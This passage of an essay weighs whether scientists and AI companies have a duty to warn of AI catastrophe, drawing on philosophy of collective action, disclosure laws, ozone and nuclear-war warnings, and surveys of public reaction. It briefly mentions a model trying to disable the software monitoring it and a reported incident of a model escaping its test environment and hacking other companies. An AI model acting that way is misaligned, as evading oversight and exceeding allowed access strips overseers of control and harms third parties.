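Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, agrees with Budolfson about such cases, and thinks that in others one person's act has no chance of making a difference. But she argues that the act can help anyway. She points out that people vote for a candidate because they want the candidate to win and think that voting makes some progress towards that, without imagining that their ballot will decide the election.

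On Nefsky's account, an act can play a part in causing an outcome without helping to bring it about. Fanciullo reports an example in which someone puts extra money into a parking meter that already runs until six o'clock, when parking becomes free. A police officer sees time left on the meter and writes no ticket. The extra money is part of what the officer sees, but it is superfluous, because there was never any risk of a ticket for lack of money. Nefsky holds that an act that could be part of what causes a good outcome helps only if, when the person acts, the outcome might still fail to happen at least partly because too few people have acted in that way.

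Fanciullo tests Nefsky's account by replacing the other donors with a single machine that will pour either 9,999 pints or none into the cart. Adding one more pint seems pointless, since only the machine can end anyone's thirst. But the outcome might still fail for lack of water, so the account seems to imply that there is a reason to add the pint. Nefsky's defenders can reply that machines do not act, so the outcome would not fail for lack of *acts*. Fanciullo then imagines 9,999 machines, each as likely to pour its pint as a human donor would be. The last donor's pint has the same effect whether the other pints come from machines or people, and Fanciullo finds it hard to believe that it helps only when they come from people.

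His objection is a good one. In another of his cases, the fate of everyone on Earth depends on the water, and few people would first ask whether the other donors were human. In *The Problem of Insignificant Hands*, Hindriks sets a stricter test for a duty to contribute. The group must have a good enough prospect of success, and the individual must be able to raise that probability to an appropriate extent. A donor whose pint could not raise it enough would have no duty to pour it.

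Nefsky's account would not defeat the inefficacy argument even if it were right. She thinks people have an imperfect duty to help in these cases, so they have to help enough of the time but not on every occasion. Someone who cares about the climate does not have to leave her car at home on any particular Sunday. Likewise, a scientist might have a duty to do her part to make the dangers of AI known, but that duty, unlike a duty to rescue, would not require her to give any particular warning.

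### One more warning among many

Suppose a parliament must debate any petition with 100,000 signatures. A woman who thinks any total up to 200,000 is equally likely for a petition on AI has a one in 200,000 chance of triggering the debate by signing. That chance is tiny, but signing takes a minute, and the debate could matter to millions of people. If the petition already has 300,000 signatures, hers is redundant unless lawmakers care about the size of the total. If it has 400 an hour before it closes, her signature has no realistic chance of triggering the debate.

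Most warnings about AI have no official threshold. Lawmakers do not count newspaper columns, and one more usually makes no difference to what they think, which is the kind of slack that Budolfson describes. How likely a warning is to help depends mainly on whether it reaches people who have not heard the danger described before, comes from someone they trust more than earlier warners, or contains new evidence. A column that repeats a familiar argument to the same readers is probably redundant.

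Small effects still count. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, objects to treating an action as useless because it is small compared with the problem. Helping one poor child get an education barely changes global poverty but may transform the child's life. Similarly, a columnist who persuades one ministerial adviser to read about AI safety may have done something useful, though she would need some reason to think this was likely.

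A company with private evidence can have a much larger effect than a commentator. Suppose lawmakers have a 20% chance of taking notice after all the warnings so far, and the other two steps still have a 10% chance each. A commentator's column raises the 20% to 20.01%. A company publishes tests in which its own model tried to disable the software monitoring it, and this raises the 20% to 40%. The column then adds one chance in a million that the catastrophe is prevented, and the company's disclosure adds one in 500. The numbers are again illustrative, but in this example the disclosure has 2,000 times the effect of the column, even though both argue for the same law.

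The company can also meet the necessity condition more easily. Thousands of people can explain in general terms why advanced AI might be dangerous, but if only the company has seen the test results, lawmakers will not learn of them unless it discloses them. The company would need a stronger excuse for silence than the commentator. In *Tarasoff*, the court wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins" and refused to let confidentiality protect a therapist's "concealed knowledge" that his patient was likely to kill.

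Miller would still hesitate to call the company's duty a duty of rescue. He thinks this duty normally arises only when the rescuer is physically close to the victim, partly because closeness usually means that nobody else can help. He allows for exceptions, such as a drone operator who spots someone in danger through a remote camera and has the only drone in the area. A company that alone knows of a dangerous fault in its model is in a similar position, while the commentator is more like one of many people on a crowded beach.

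### Sharing the duty fairly

Several companies might discover the same fault at about the same time. One disclosure would be enough, so each could wait for another to make it, and the public might never hear of the fault. The first company to disclose it might also lose customers to rivals that kept quiet.

Miller thinks that when several people could carry out a rescue, the duty first belongs to all of them together. They have to divide the task fairly, and each owes only their share. Shares do not have to be equal, since some people can help more easily than others, but the group may not choose someone because of prejudice. Companies could meet such a duty by publishing their findings together, so that none suffers alone for speaking. Employees can do something similar, as the thirteen who signed the letter on the right to warn did. On this view, it would be unfair to leave the warning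 to a junior researcher who would lose her career, if a professor with a secure job has the same evidence.

In one of Miller's examples, Alice tries to organise the bystanders on a beach to rescue a bather and offers to be the one who swims, but the others are indifferent or obstructive. Miller thinks she has a strong moral reason to save the bather, and perhaps a humanitarian duty, but not a duty of justice. He compares this with a case in which two unrelated people borrow a car and accidentally damage it. If one refuses to pay for his half of the repair, the other does not automatically owe the whole bill.

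Critics reply that the bather will die if Alice stays on the beach, whereas the owner of the car only loses money. Singer would add that the bystanders' inaction does not reduce her obligation at all. Miller answers that the bather can complain about the others but not about Alice, who was ready to do her share. He would say the same of a rescuer who saves one of five victims while four other people walk away from the rest.

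Singer's and Miller's views would often lead to the same act when the warning is about AI. If four companies hide a dangerous fault and the fifth can reveal it with a modest sacrifice, Singer thinks the fifth must speak, and Miller thinks it has at least a very strong reason to. They disagree about what others may do if it stays silent. Miller thinks people may generally enforce a duty of justice but not a humanitarian one. So if the fifth company had offered to publish jointly and the other four had refused, Miller's view would let others force those four to speak, but not the fifth.

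## Have warnings without protective advice reduced other hazards?

The odds in the example of the scientist who warns lawmakers were invented, but earlier hazards give some evidence about how often real warnings work when the people who hear them can do little to protect themselves. It is usually easy to find out whether the danger shrank after the warning, but much harder to show that the warning caused the decline, because regulations, prices and technology were changing at the same time.

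### Drinking-water reports

Since 1999, American community water systems, which supply people's homes all year round, have had to give customers an annual report on the contaminants in their water and any violations of federal standards. A customer who learns that last year's water contained too many bacteria usually can't switch suppliers, because nearly all are local monopolies. He can buy bottled water, move to another town or complain.

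Economists could measure the rules' effect because the requirements varied with the size of the supplier. Bennear and Olmstead explain in *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality* that suppliers serving at least 10,000 people had to mail the report to every household, while smaller ones only had to make it available. Their 2008 article, *The impacts of the "right to know"*, followed 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. It compared the change in violations among suppliers that had to mail the report with the change among those that did not. This difference-in-differences design cancels out anything that affected both groups equally, such as a wet year. Before the rule, the large suppliers broke a standard about once every two years. Mailing the reports cut their total violations by 30–44% and the more serious health violations by 40–57%.

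Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, extended the work to 46,900 suppliers across the country. Their main comparison used a lower threshold of 500 customers. Suppliers above it had to publish the report, for instance in a local newspaper, while smaller ones only had to provide it on request. The economists matched each larger supplier with a small one in the same region that had a similar water source, type of ownership and record of violations. Publication cut health violations by about 0.04 per supplier per year from an average of 0.12, or about 33%. Across the roughly 21,000 suppliers above the threshold, that is some 800 fewer violations a year. The effect lasted until the data ended in 2001. The economists also tested false start dates for the rule in each year from 1994 to 1997 and found no effect.

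The national result has weak points. It disappeared in one test that left out suppliers with more than 10,000 customers, so the larger suppliers may account for most of it. Government auditors estimated that states correctly reported only 76% of health violations to the federal database. Some suppliers may have learned to time their tests to avoid recording a violation, which the economists could not check. Mailing the report had no clear effect beyond that of publishing it, unlike in Massachusetts.

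It is also unclear why the suppliers improved. After the Massachusetts study, Bennear and Olmstead thought that suppliers were responding to political pressure, or expected some. Suppliers could hardly have learned of their own violations from the reports, since they already had to report them to the state. Bennear and Olmstead came to doubt the political explanation when they found much the same effect nationally in rich and poor counties, and in Democratic and Republican ones. They now think it more likely that the annual report pushed managers to learn how to run their systems better. But county figures are a crude guide to a supplier's own customers, and managers everywhere may dislike admitting to violations in public.

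In either case the benefit came from the suppliers rather than from the customers' own precautions. The Transparency Policy Project complains that the reports improved little over the years in scope, quality or use, so many customers probably never read them. Those customers still got cleaner water. The causal evidence for this indirect help is stronger than in any of the cases that follow because there were comparison groups.

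### The Toxics Release Inventory

In December 1984 gas from a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people living nearby. Two years later Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, which requires American factories to report how much of each listed chemical they release every year. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures, but the inventory does not limit releases, and neighbours can do little themselves except move away. The Regulatory Review's *Toxics Release Inventory* (2012) says the aim was to give neighbours, consumers and activists the information they needed to put pressure on polluters.

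Reported releases fell by 44% after the reports became compulsory, and by 58% between 1988 and 2005. Part of the reason seems to be that bad publicity cost shareholders money, which led managers to cut emissions. The economist James Hamilton found that when the EPA published the first figures in June 1989, shares in the companies concerned fell by more than market movements could explain. The average company lost $4.1 million in value that day. *Information As Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose shares fell furthest went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industry.

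Later researchers questioned how much of the fall was real, partly because a factory has to report a chemical only if it uses more than a certain amount. A factory that drops just below the limit disappears from the data, although it may pollute almost as much as before. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated that such gaps could account for up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts.

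De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the emissions factories reported with what the EPA's air monitors measured. Large reported falls did not always show up at the monitors. They also checked the numbers against Benford's law, which describes how, in many kinds of data, far more figures begin with 1 than with 9. People who make up or guess numbers tend not to reproduce this pattern. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not fit the pattern that the monitor data had led them to expect, so the factories were probably not reporting those emissions accurately.

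Even where releases did fall, publicity may not have caused it. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, a US Census Bureau working paper, found that oil refineries had become much cleaner since 1987. But much of the improvement was a by-product of ordinary regulation of other pollutants, since equipment that removes one pollutant often removes others. Refineries also released less in states with strict rules on toxic chemicals. Oil companies' share prices fell when the figures were published, but the fall was not statistically significant once the paper corrected for every company's figures coming out on the same day. If the inventory did help, it was most likely through state and local governments that used the figures.

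*Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, in the *California Law Review*, goes further and concludes that the inventory has not led to meaningful cuts, because companies mostly changed their paperwork or sent their waste elsewhere. That seems too strong. The refineries did get cleaner, and Bennear's upper estimate still leaves 60% of the Massachusetts decline for other explanations. The EPA (2024) reports that releases were 21% lower in 2022 than in 2013. But large factories across the country had to start reporting at about the same time, so researchers have no good comparison group of similar factories that kept their figures private. The warning plausibly did some good, but nobody has measured how much.

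### Proposition 65

Proposition 65, which California voters passed in 1986, requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to significant amounts of chemicals that the state lists as causing cancer, birth defects or other reproductive harm. The list has about 900 chemicals. A shopper who reads the warning on a bottle can decide not to buy it, and tort lawyers defend product warnings because they allow this kind of informed choice. But people learn almost nothing useful from the same warning at the entrance to a car park.

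Such signs are everywhere because the law makes it risky not to warn. Private plaintiffs can sue a business that fails to warn, and penalties run up to $2,500 a day for each violation. An unnecessary sign costs very little, so many businesses warn about everything, and people stop reading. The *California Law Review* article notes that Californians often ignore the warnings, while a Newser summary is titled *California Warning Labels Have Become a Joke. But They Work*.

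California's warnings about toxic chemicals may work because companies would rather change their products than post them. Silent Spring Institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law* (2025) describes the institute's study with the University of California, Berkeley. According to Scientific American, the researchers interviewed business leaders in dozens of industries, and many of their companies had reduced the amounts of listed chemicals in their products or dropped them. Newser reports that 63% had also changed products sold outside California. One of the researchers said companies consistently preferred removing a chemical to posting a warning about it, partly to avoid being sued.

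*Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent* repeats the state's own list of successes, which includes removing the solvent trichloroethylene from most correction fluids and toluene from most nail polishes. Women who work in nail salons benefited from the removal of toluene whether or not they had ever read a label.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence on drinking water. The companies were anonymous, they were describing their own good behaviour, and a company that had ignored the law had little reason to give an interview. A separate study covered in Silent Spring Institute's *People's exposure to toxic chemicals declined in the U.S.* found that exposure to specific listed chemicals had fallen in California and across the country. The researchers think Proposition 65 was part of the reason, but federal rules or worries among shoppers elsewhere could also explain a nationwide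 fall. Companies can also replace a listed chemical with a similar unlisted one, as some did when they swapped bisphenol A for bisphenol S in plastics.

Over-warning seems to have made the labels less useful to shoppers without stopping manufacturers from removing chemicals. A shopper who no longer notices the labels is still safer if the chemical is gone. Manufacturers remove chemicals mainly because they could be sued, though, and most public warnings carry no such threat. For example, a scientist who writes a newspaper column about AI cannot sue the companies that ignore it.

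### *The Day After*

The disclosure laws dealt with pollution, which one company or supplier can usually reduce by itself. Warnings about nuclear war can reduce the danger only by influencing governments. The most famous of these warnings was a television film.

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC showed *The Day After*, in which nuclear missiles destroy Kansas City and people in nearby towns die slowly of radiation sickness. According to Overpeck (2012), in *Remember! It's Only a Movie!*, about 100 million people watched it. The film offered no protective advice and contradicted some earlier official advice. Early in Ronald Reagan's presidency, Thomas Jones of the Defense Department had said that people could survive in ditches covered with doors and earth, "if there are enough shovels to go around". Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, who wanted both superpowers to stop building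 nuclear weapons, organised viewing parties and hoped for a surge of support.

Social scientists knew the date of the broadcast in advance, so they could question people before and after it. They came to different conclusions:

- Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the film and again afterwards. The salience of nuclear war had risen, meaning how high it ranked among people's concerns. People thought themselves less likely to survive a nuclear war and had less desire to. They also felt less able to help prevent one, and yet they were more likely to say they intended to take part in anti-nuclear activities.
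- Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random samples across the country before and after the broadcast on the same evening. They also checked how many people contacted the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and anti-nuclear groups. They found no change in views on weapons or nuclear war and no new wave of activism. The one surprise was a rally behind the President.
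- *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, a dissertation, found that seeing the film had no effect on attitudes or behaviour. People who already felt they had some control over political events were more likely to watch it.

The first two studies conflict less than they seem to. Schofield and Pavelchak measured feelings and intentions, while Crossen and colleagues measured policy views and behavior, and people often fail to do what they intend. Support for a freeze also had little room to grow, since as many as eight in ten Americans already backed one in 1982 polls cited by Overpeck, although about as many doubted that the Soviet Union would comply.

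Schofield and Pavelchak found many of the effects in their whole sample, including people who had not seen the film. They suggest that the controversy around the film also had an influence. Other events in those weeks may also explain the effects. West Germany's parliament voted on 22 November to accept new American missiles, and the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks the next day. The survey cannot separate these influences because it had no group of people who had heard nothing about either the film or the missiles. Powell adds in a master's thesis that Americans' expectation of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and was falling by the time the film appeared, and that neither the film nor the publicity about nuclear winter made war seem more imminent.

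Witte's model of fear appeals would predict the loss of personal efficacy after a frightening message with no advice, but not the rise in intentions. That rise is somewhat encouraging for people who want to warn the public about AI. But Overpeck concludes only that the film had little impact on opinion about the freeze and that it drew many Americans into the debate.

Reagan may have been the most important viewer of the film *The Day After*, which he saw at Camp David about a month before it aired. He wrote in his diary that it was "very effective" and had left him "greatly depressed". Craig (2023) argues that the events of autumn 1983, including the film, led to a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy. In 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that abolished a class of nuclear missiles.

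It is hard to give the film much credit for that. In the full diary entry, which Mental Floss quotes, Reagan wrote that the United States must do all it can "to have a deterrent" and see that nuclear war never happens. An opponent of the freeze could have written the same. That autumn the Soviet air force had also shot down a Korean airliner, and a NATO exercise had alarmed the Soviet military. The treaty also depended on Mikhail Gorbachev, who did not come to power until 1985. The film may have strengthened what Reagan already felt, but the only evidence is the timing and a few lines in his diary.

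### CFCs and the ozone layer

Scientists had more success with chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland published a paper in *Nature* arguing that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, break apart in strong sunlight and release chlorine, which would destroy ozone, the gas that shields the Earth from much of the sun's ultraviolet light. Molina and Rowland then warned the public and called for a ban on releasing CFCs.

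An individual could do little about the danger from ozone depletion. She could wear a hat or stop buying spray cans, but the ozone above her also depended on everyone else's cans. In 1987 newspapers reported that Donald Hodel, the US interior secretary, had suggested hats, sunglasses and sunscreen as an alternative to a treaty, and critics pointed out that these would not protect fish and crops.

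The warnings worked in two stages. In the first, Americans bought fewer aerosols, and in 1975 the household-products company Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. The US government banned them from most aerosols in 1978, but other uses kept growing and public interest faded. The second stage began in 1985, when scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, committing them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They later agreed to phase them out completely. According to a United Nations scientific assessment released in January 2023, the ozone over Antarctica was expected to recover to its 1980 level by about 2066.

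We can't observe what would have happened if Molina and Rowland had kept quiet, but the historical evidence that their work made a difference is fairly strong. Before 1974 almost nobody suspected CFCs of damaging the ozone layer, and companies had no other reason to give up chemicals that were cheap, stable and safe to handle. Without the research there would have been no treaty. How much the *public* warning added is less clear, since scientists might have persuaded officials privately. The aerosol boycott is the best evidence that it added something, because shoppers acted before the federal government did.

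Other things also helped reduce CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, fought regulation for years, but it expected to sell the substitutes, and in 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. American officials had also estimated that the skin cancer deaths avoided would be worth far more than the cost of controls. And governments acted before the science was certain. The chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, later wrote that the delegates set aside the Antarctic ozone hole during the talks because its cause was not yet proven.

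### Climate change

The warnings about climate change resemble those about CFCs. In both cases, atmospheric scientists discovered a danger that nobody could escape alone, told the public, and asked governments to cut emissions. In June 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told a US Senate committee that global warming had begun. Scientists have repeated the message since, including in six rounds of reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Governments signed a framework treaty in 1992, and campaigners have organised some of the largest protests in history.

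Despite clear and well-evidenced warnings about climate change since 1988, the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from about 22 billion tonnes in 1990 to more than 37 billion in 2023. The warnings may have kept emissions from rising further. They helped persuade governments to subsidise solar and wind power, which are now often cheaper than coal.

The climate scientists were at least as trustworthy as Molina and Rowland, who had warned about CFCs, and their evidence was at least as strong. A few companies made CFCs and could make something else, but fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy, and in 1988 nothing could replace them at a similar price.

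### What the successes have in common

The drinking-water reports, Proposition 65 and the CFC warnings share four features, though the evidence that they worked varies. The table compares them with the warnings about climate change and AI catastrophe.

| Feature | Drinking water | Proposition 65 | CFCs | Climate change | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few, identifiable parties control the hazard | Yes, the local supplier | Yes, the seller | Yes, a few large producers | No | Yes, for the most advanced systems |
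| People can measure the harm, or something close to it | Yes | Yes, the chemical in the product | Yes, especially after 1985 | Yes | Only indirectly |
| A remedy exists at a tolerable cost | Yes | Often | Yes | Not in 1988; partly now | Disputed |
| Someone can penalise inaction | Yes, regulators | Yes, private plaintiffs | Yes, shoppers and then governments | Seldom | Rarely so far |

AI catastrophe clearly has the first feature. The companies that build the most advanced systems are few and well known, as CFC producers were, so a warning can be addressed to them by name.

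Researchers mostly cannot track the risk of extinction from AI as they tracked ozone loss, because there is no partial extinction to measure. They can test whether a model helps people make weapons or tries to evade its controls, but they disagree about what the results imply outside the test. British measurements over Antarctica ended a long dispute about whether ozone loss was serious. An AI incident might do the same for AI risk if it were bad enough to convince people without being the catastrophe itself.

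Opinions differ most on the third feature. One remedy, not building the most dangerous systems, is easy to describe and needs no invention. But it would be expensive for AI companies, which would be giving up their main product rather than one ingredient in it. DuPont could sell a substitute for CFCs, but it is not obvious what an AI company would sell instead. In this respect AI looks more like fossil fuels, though it would look more like CFCs if researchers found a cheap way to make advanced systems safe. Penalties for inaction, the last feature, depend largely on AI laws, which are recent and still changing.

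These features come from a handful of cases, and different cases might produce a different list. Climate change suggests that measuring a harm accurately is not enough to reduce it, since warming has continued even though scientists have measured it very carefully.

The cases also differ in who gave the warning. For drinking water, toxic releases and Proposition 65, the law required whoever controlled the hazard to disclose it year after year. These cases are evidence that disclosure by AI companies could reduce the danger, which supports a duty on those companies to warn. They are much weaker evidence that a warning from a scientist or columnist with no control over any AI system could do the same. The closest precedents for that kind of warning are the ozone warnings, the nuclear film and the climate warnings, and only the ozone warnings clearly led to a large reduction in the hazard.

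## Do warnings of AI catastrophe move the public to act?

Shoppers who worried about the ozone layer could boycott aerosols, but someone who reads a warning about AI would probably do more by signing a petition, joining a campaign or changing her vote. Researchers have tried to find out whether warnings of AI catastrophe lead people to do such things, and have measured four outcomes that are easy to confuse:

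- *Concern*: how worried people are about AI.
- *Support*: whether they favour a law when a pollster asks about it.
- *Salience*: how high AI ranks among the problems they consider important.
- *Action*: what they do.

People may tell pollsters that AI frightens them and that the government should regulate it, but then vote based on food prices.

### Concern

Warnings of AI catastrophe make people more worried about it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic risk, as a source of present problems such as bias, or as a benefit. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about present problems. Participants remained much more worried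 about present problems than about catastrophe.

Critics of extinction warnings say that they distract people from harm that AI is already doing. If they do, that distraction would count against the warnings under the efficacy condition. The experiments suggest that the effect is small, at least for readers. They don't show whether lawmakers and journalists, who have limited time, neglect present harms when they take up the risk of extinction.

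Johanna, an Oxford master's student, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read a fearful, hopeful or mixed article about catastrophic AI risk. The fearful article raised people's estimates of the risk the most, measured on a scale from 1 to 7. Among its readers, 9% called the risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. But readers found the fearful article less credible, which offset some of its effect. Johanna acknowledges that she tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses. She also used only one article of each kind, so something other than tone may explain the differences.

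A live audience also became more worried. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a short talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares 2026) compares the before and after survey answers of 89 of the roughly 180 people present. Their average estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

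The survey had no control group, and the audience had just spent an hour with a speaker whose book title made his view clear. The audience was also unusual, since its median estimate before the talk was about 50%, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%.

Credibility also came up in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), which describes focus groups where people turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. In late July 2026, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the script instead described how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked others, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This persuaded both groups much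 more, and many participants were horrified.

Engagious does not report its sample size or name a sponsor. It also changed other parts of the script between the rounds, so the incident may not explain the whole difference. But the finding is some evidence that an incident can convince people whom predictions do not.

It is harder to say whether years of warnings have raised concern among the public as a whole, because writers cite the Seismic Foundation, which works to mobilise the public about AI, for two conflicting claims. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) write in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that concern about losing control of AI has held steady at around 60%. Others cite Seismic for a fall from 67% to 36% in two years.

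Seismic's survey cannot establish either trend by itself, because it was conducted only once, in June 2025, with about 2,000 people in each of five countries. The 67% presumably comes from an earlier poll. Trippenbach and colleagues also compare Seismic's result with a British government survey from 2023. Comparing polls that asked different questions in different countries can easily produce a rise, a fall or no change. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely American voters on 10 and 11 June, found a much higher figure, with 84% agreeing that the risk of losing control was serious and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it. That statement combines two claims, and people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them. No good evidence shows that concern about loss of control has risen or fallen since 2023.

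### Support for regulation

Most people already favour regulating AI. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 78% preferred mandatory safety standards and 8% preferred no regulation. When the alternative was a temporary ban on more powerful systems, 66% preferred standards and 21% preferred the ban. The poll also found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the wording. In Britain, *UK Compass*, a survey of 2,774 adults, found that the public overwhelmingly favours more active regulation.

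Support is so high that a warning can't add much. Johanna asked her participants whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support above the control group's level, and the differences between their effects were small enough to be due to chance. People who thought regulation would work were more likely to support it, as the extended parallel process model predicts. The fearful article raised support for a six-month pause in some AI development more than the others did.

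Warnings of catastrophe may not be necessary to win public support for specific AI policies. Engagious found that participants backed measures such as government tests of AI systems and a duty to report incidents, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Campaigners who wanted only public approval for those measures could perhaps get it by talking about jobs and children instead.

### Salience

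Broad approval puts little pressure on politicians if voters care more about other things. In Seismic's survey, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Polls that don't ask for a ranking can give a different impression, because people can agree to any number of priorities. In July 2023, 70% of American voters in a poll for the AI Policy Institute agreed with the Center for AI Safety that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

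Google searches show a similar lack of interest. Trippenbach and colleagues looked at searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Those for "AI extinction" rose from a very low base to a peak in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement. The international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park that November had little effect. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, and the part an AI chatbot may have played in it. Searches are a crude measure of salience, since a voter can care about an issue without looking it up. Still, Raine's death seems to have done more to interest people in regulating AI than the warning about extinction.

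The salience of AI may be rising. In June 2026, 74% of voters told the AI Policy Institute that AI would become a more important political issue, though they were predicting other people's priorities as much as stating their own. The poll came before the Hugging Face incident, which most people in Engagious's focus groups still had not heard of in August.

### Action

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which messages about AI would make people act. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the most and least compelling for prompting an action such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, those about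 inequality and mental health did poorly, and those about existential risk came last.

The method forces a ranking, so one theme had to come last even if all six would have moved people. The study also had no control group. Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message could drag down its average, as happened with mental health. Still, existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups. Its best result was fourth out of six, among people aged 18 to 24.

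The result also does not apply to all warnings of AI catastrophe. An attack with a weapon that AI helped to build could be an AI catastrophe, and messages about such weapons did better than messages about extinction, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

The bigger weakness is that people may not know what would move them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* reports a trial with 350,000 people. People told the researchers that gentle, polite climate messages would motivate them, but in the trial, urgent messages that told people what to do worked better. Extinction messages might also do better in practice than in a ranking, or they might do worse.

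Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring action. Its March 2026 trial randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, following an analysis plan fixed in advance. The reported scores on an index of their willingness to act were 100 for environmental harm, 58 for job losses, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for human extinction. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index rates each harm relative to the highest-scoring one. If so, the 14 does not mean that 14% of people were willing to act on extinction, or that reading about it had no effect.

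By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of the participants had reportedly signed a real petition for AI regulation, a higher share than most campaigns could expect. But the figure covers everyone in the trial, so it doesn't show how many signed because they had read about extinction. Some would have signed anyway, and people who have just spent several minutes thinking about the dangers of AI are more likely than usual to sign.

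The AI issue that worries people most may not be the one they are most willing to act on. According to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*, Social Change Lab found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. The Contentious Politics of AI Network inferred from this, in its *Monthly contestation updates* (2026), that such weapons were the most likely cause of protest. In the reported trial results, however, environmental harm ranked highest for willingness to act.

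A plausible explanation is that people act when a harm seems specific and immediate and they believe they can stop it. Residents who oppose a data centre can object to the planning application, and the same newsletter lists refusals in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Edinburgh. Councils have no comparable process for superintelligence. Job losses seem to be an intermediate case. Trippenbach and colleagues found in focus groups that people cared deeply about losing their jobs to AI but rarely connected this with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

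The protests so far have been small. A participant, writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), called a march through London on 28 February 2026 the biggest protest yet about the use of AI. She wrote that thousands took part, but another figure is about 300. Only some of the marchers had come about extinction. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, PauseAI UK, which wants to pause AI development, and Pull the Plug, which campaigns against the harm AI is already doing, turned out in equal numbers. Even thousands would be few compared with the majority of British adults who say they want more regulation.

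In Johanna's experiment, people who read the fearful or the hopeful article were more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information or talk to someone about AI risk in the next six months. The effects were fairly small, and she did not check whether anyone did so.

### Who ran the studies

Several of these studies come from people who want the public to worry about AI, or to do something about it.

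| Study | Who ran it or paid for it | Closest it came to measuring action |
|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Political scientists at the University of Zurich | Concern only |
| Johanna | A student, with money from Lightspeed Grants | Intention to read or talk about AI risk |
| Kestin and Soares | The speaker and the moderator of the event | Agreement that AI risk should be a global priority |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Staff of the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations | Choice of the message most likely to make them act |
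| Social Change Lab's trial | Social Change Lab, whose recent funders include the Climate Emergency Fund | Signing a real petition |
| AI Policy Institute | The institute itself | Support for laws |

The study with the least connection to campaigners measured only concern. Soares had an obvious interest in finding that his talk worked. Trippenbach and colleagues take the danger of extinction seriously, so they would not have hoped to find that extinction messages fail. But they also advise campaigns to talk about jobs and children, which gives them a reason to find that those themes work. Social Change Lab gets money from climate funders and found that environmental harm moved people most. Fixing the analysis in advance limits how much such interests can affect a result, but researchers still choose which harms to test and how to describe them.

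### Preventing a catastrophe by warning of something else

Trippenbach and colleagues propose that campaigners keep trying to prevent extinction by mobilising people about jobs and children, then pressing for laws that would also reduce that risk. An outcry over chatbots and suicide, for example, might lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which could help catch a model that might cause a catastrophe.

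They admit that this may not happen. Lawmakers could respond with only age limits on chatbots, and voters who had campaigned for those limits would have no particular reason to object. The plan also requires somebody who knows about the larger danger to write the laws with it in mind. Engagious recommends a script that starts with jobs, children and data centres, goes on to the Hugging Face incident, and only then raises catastrophe and the laws that might prevent it. This avoids recruiting people for one cause and using their support for another.

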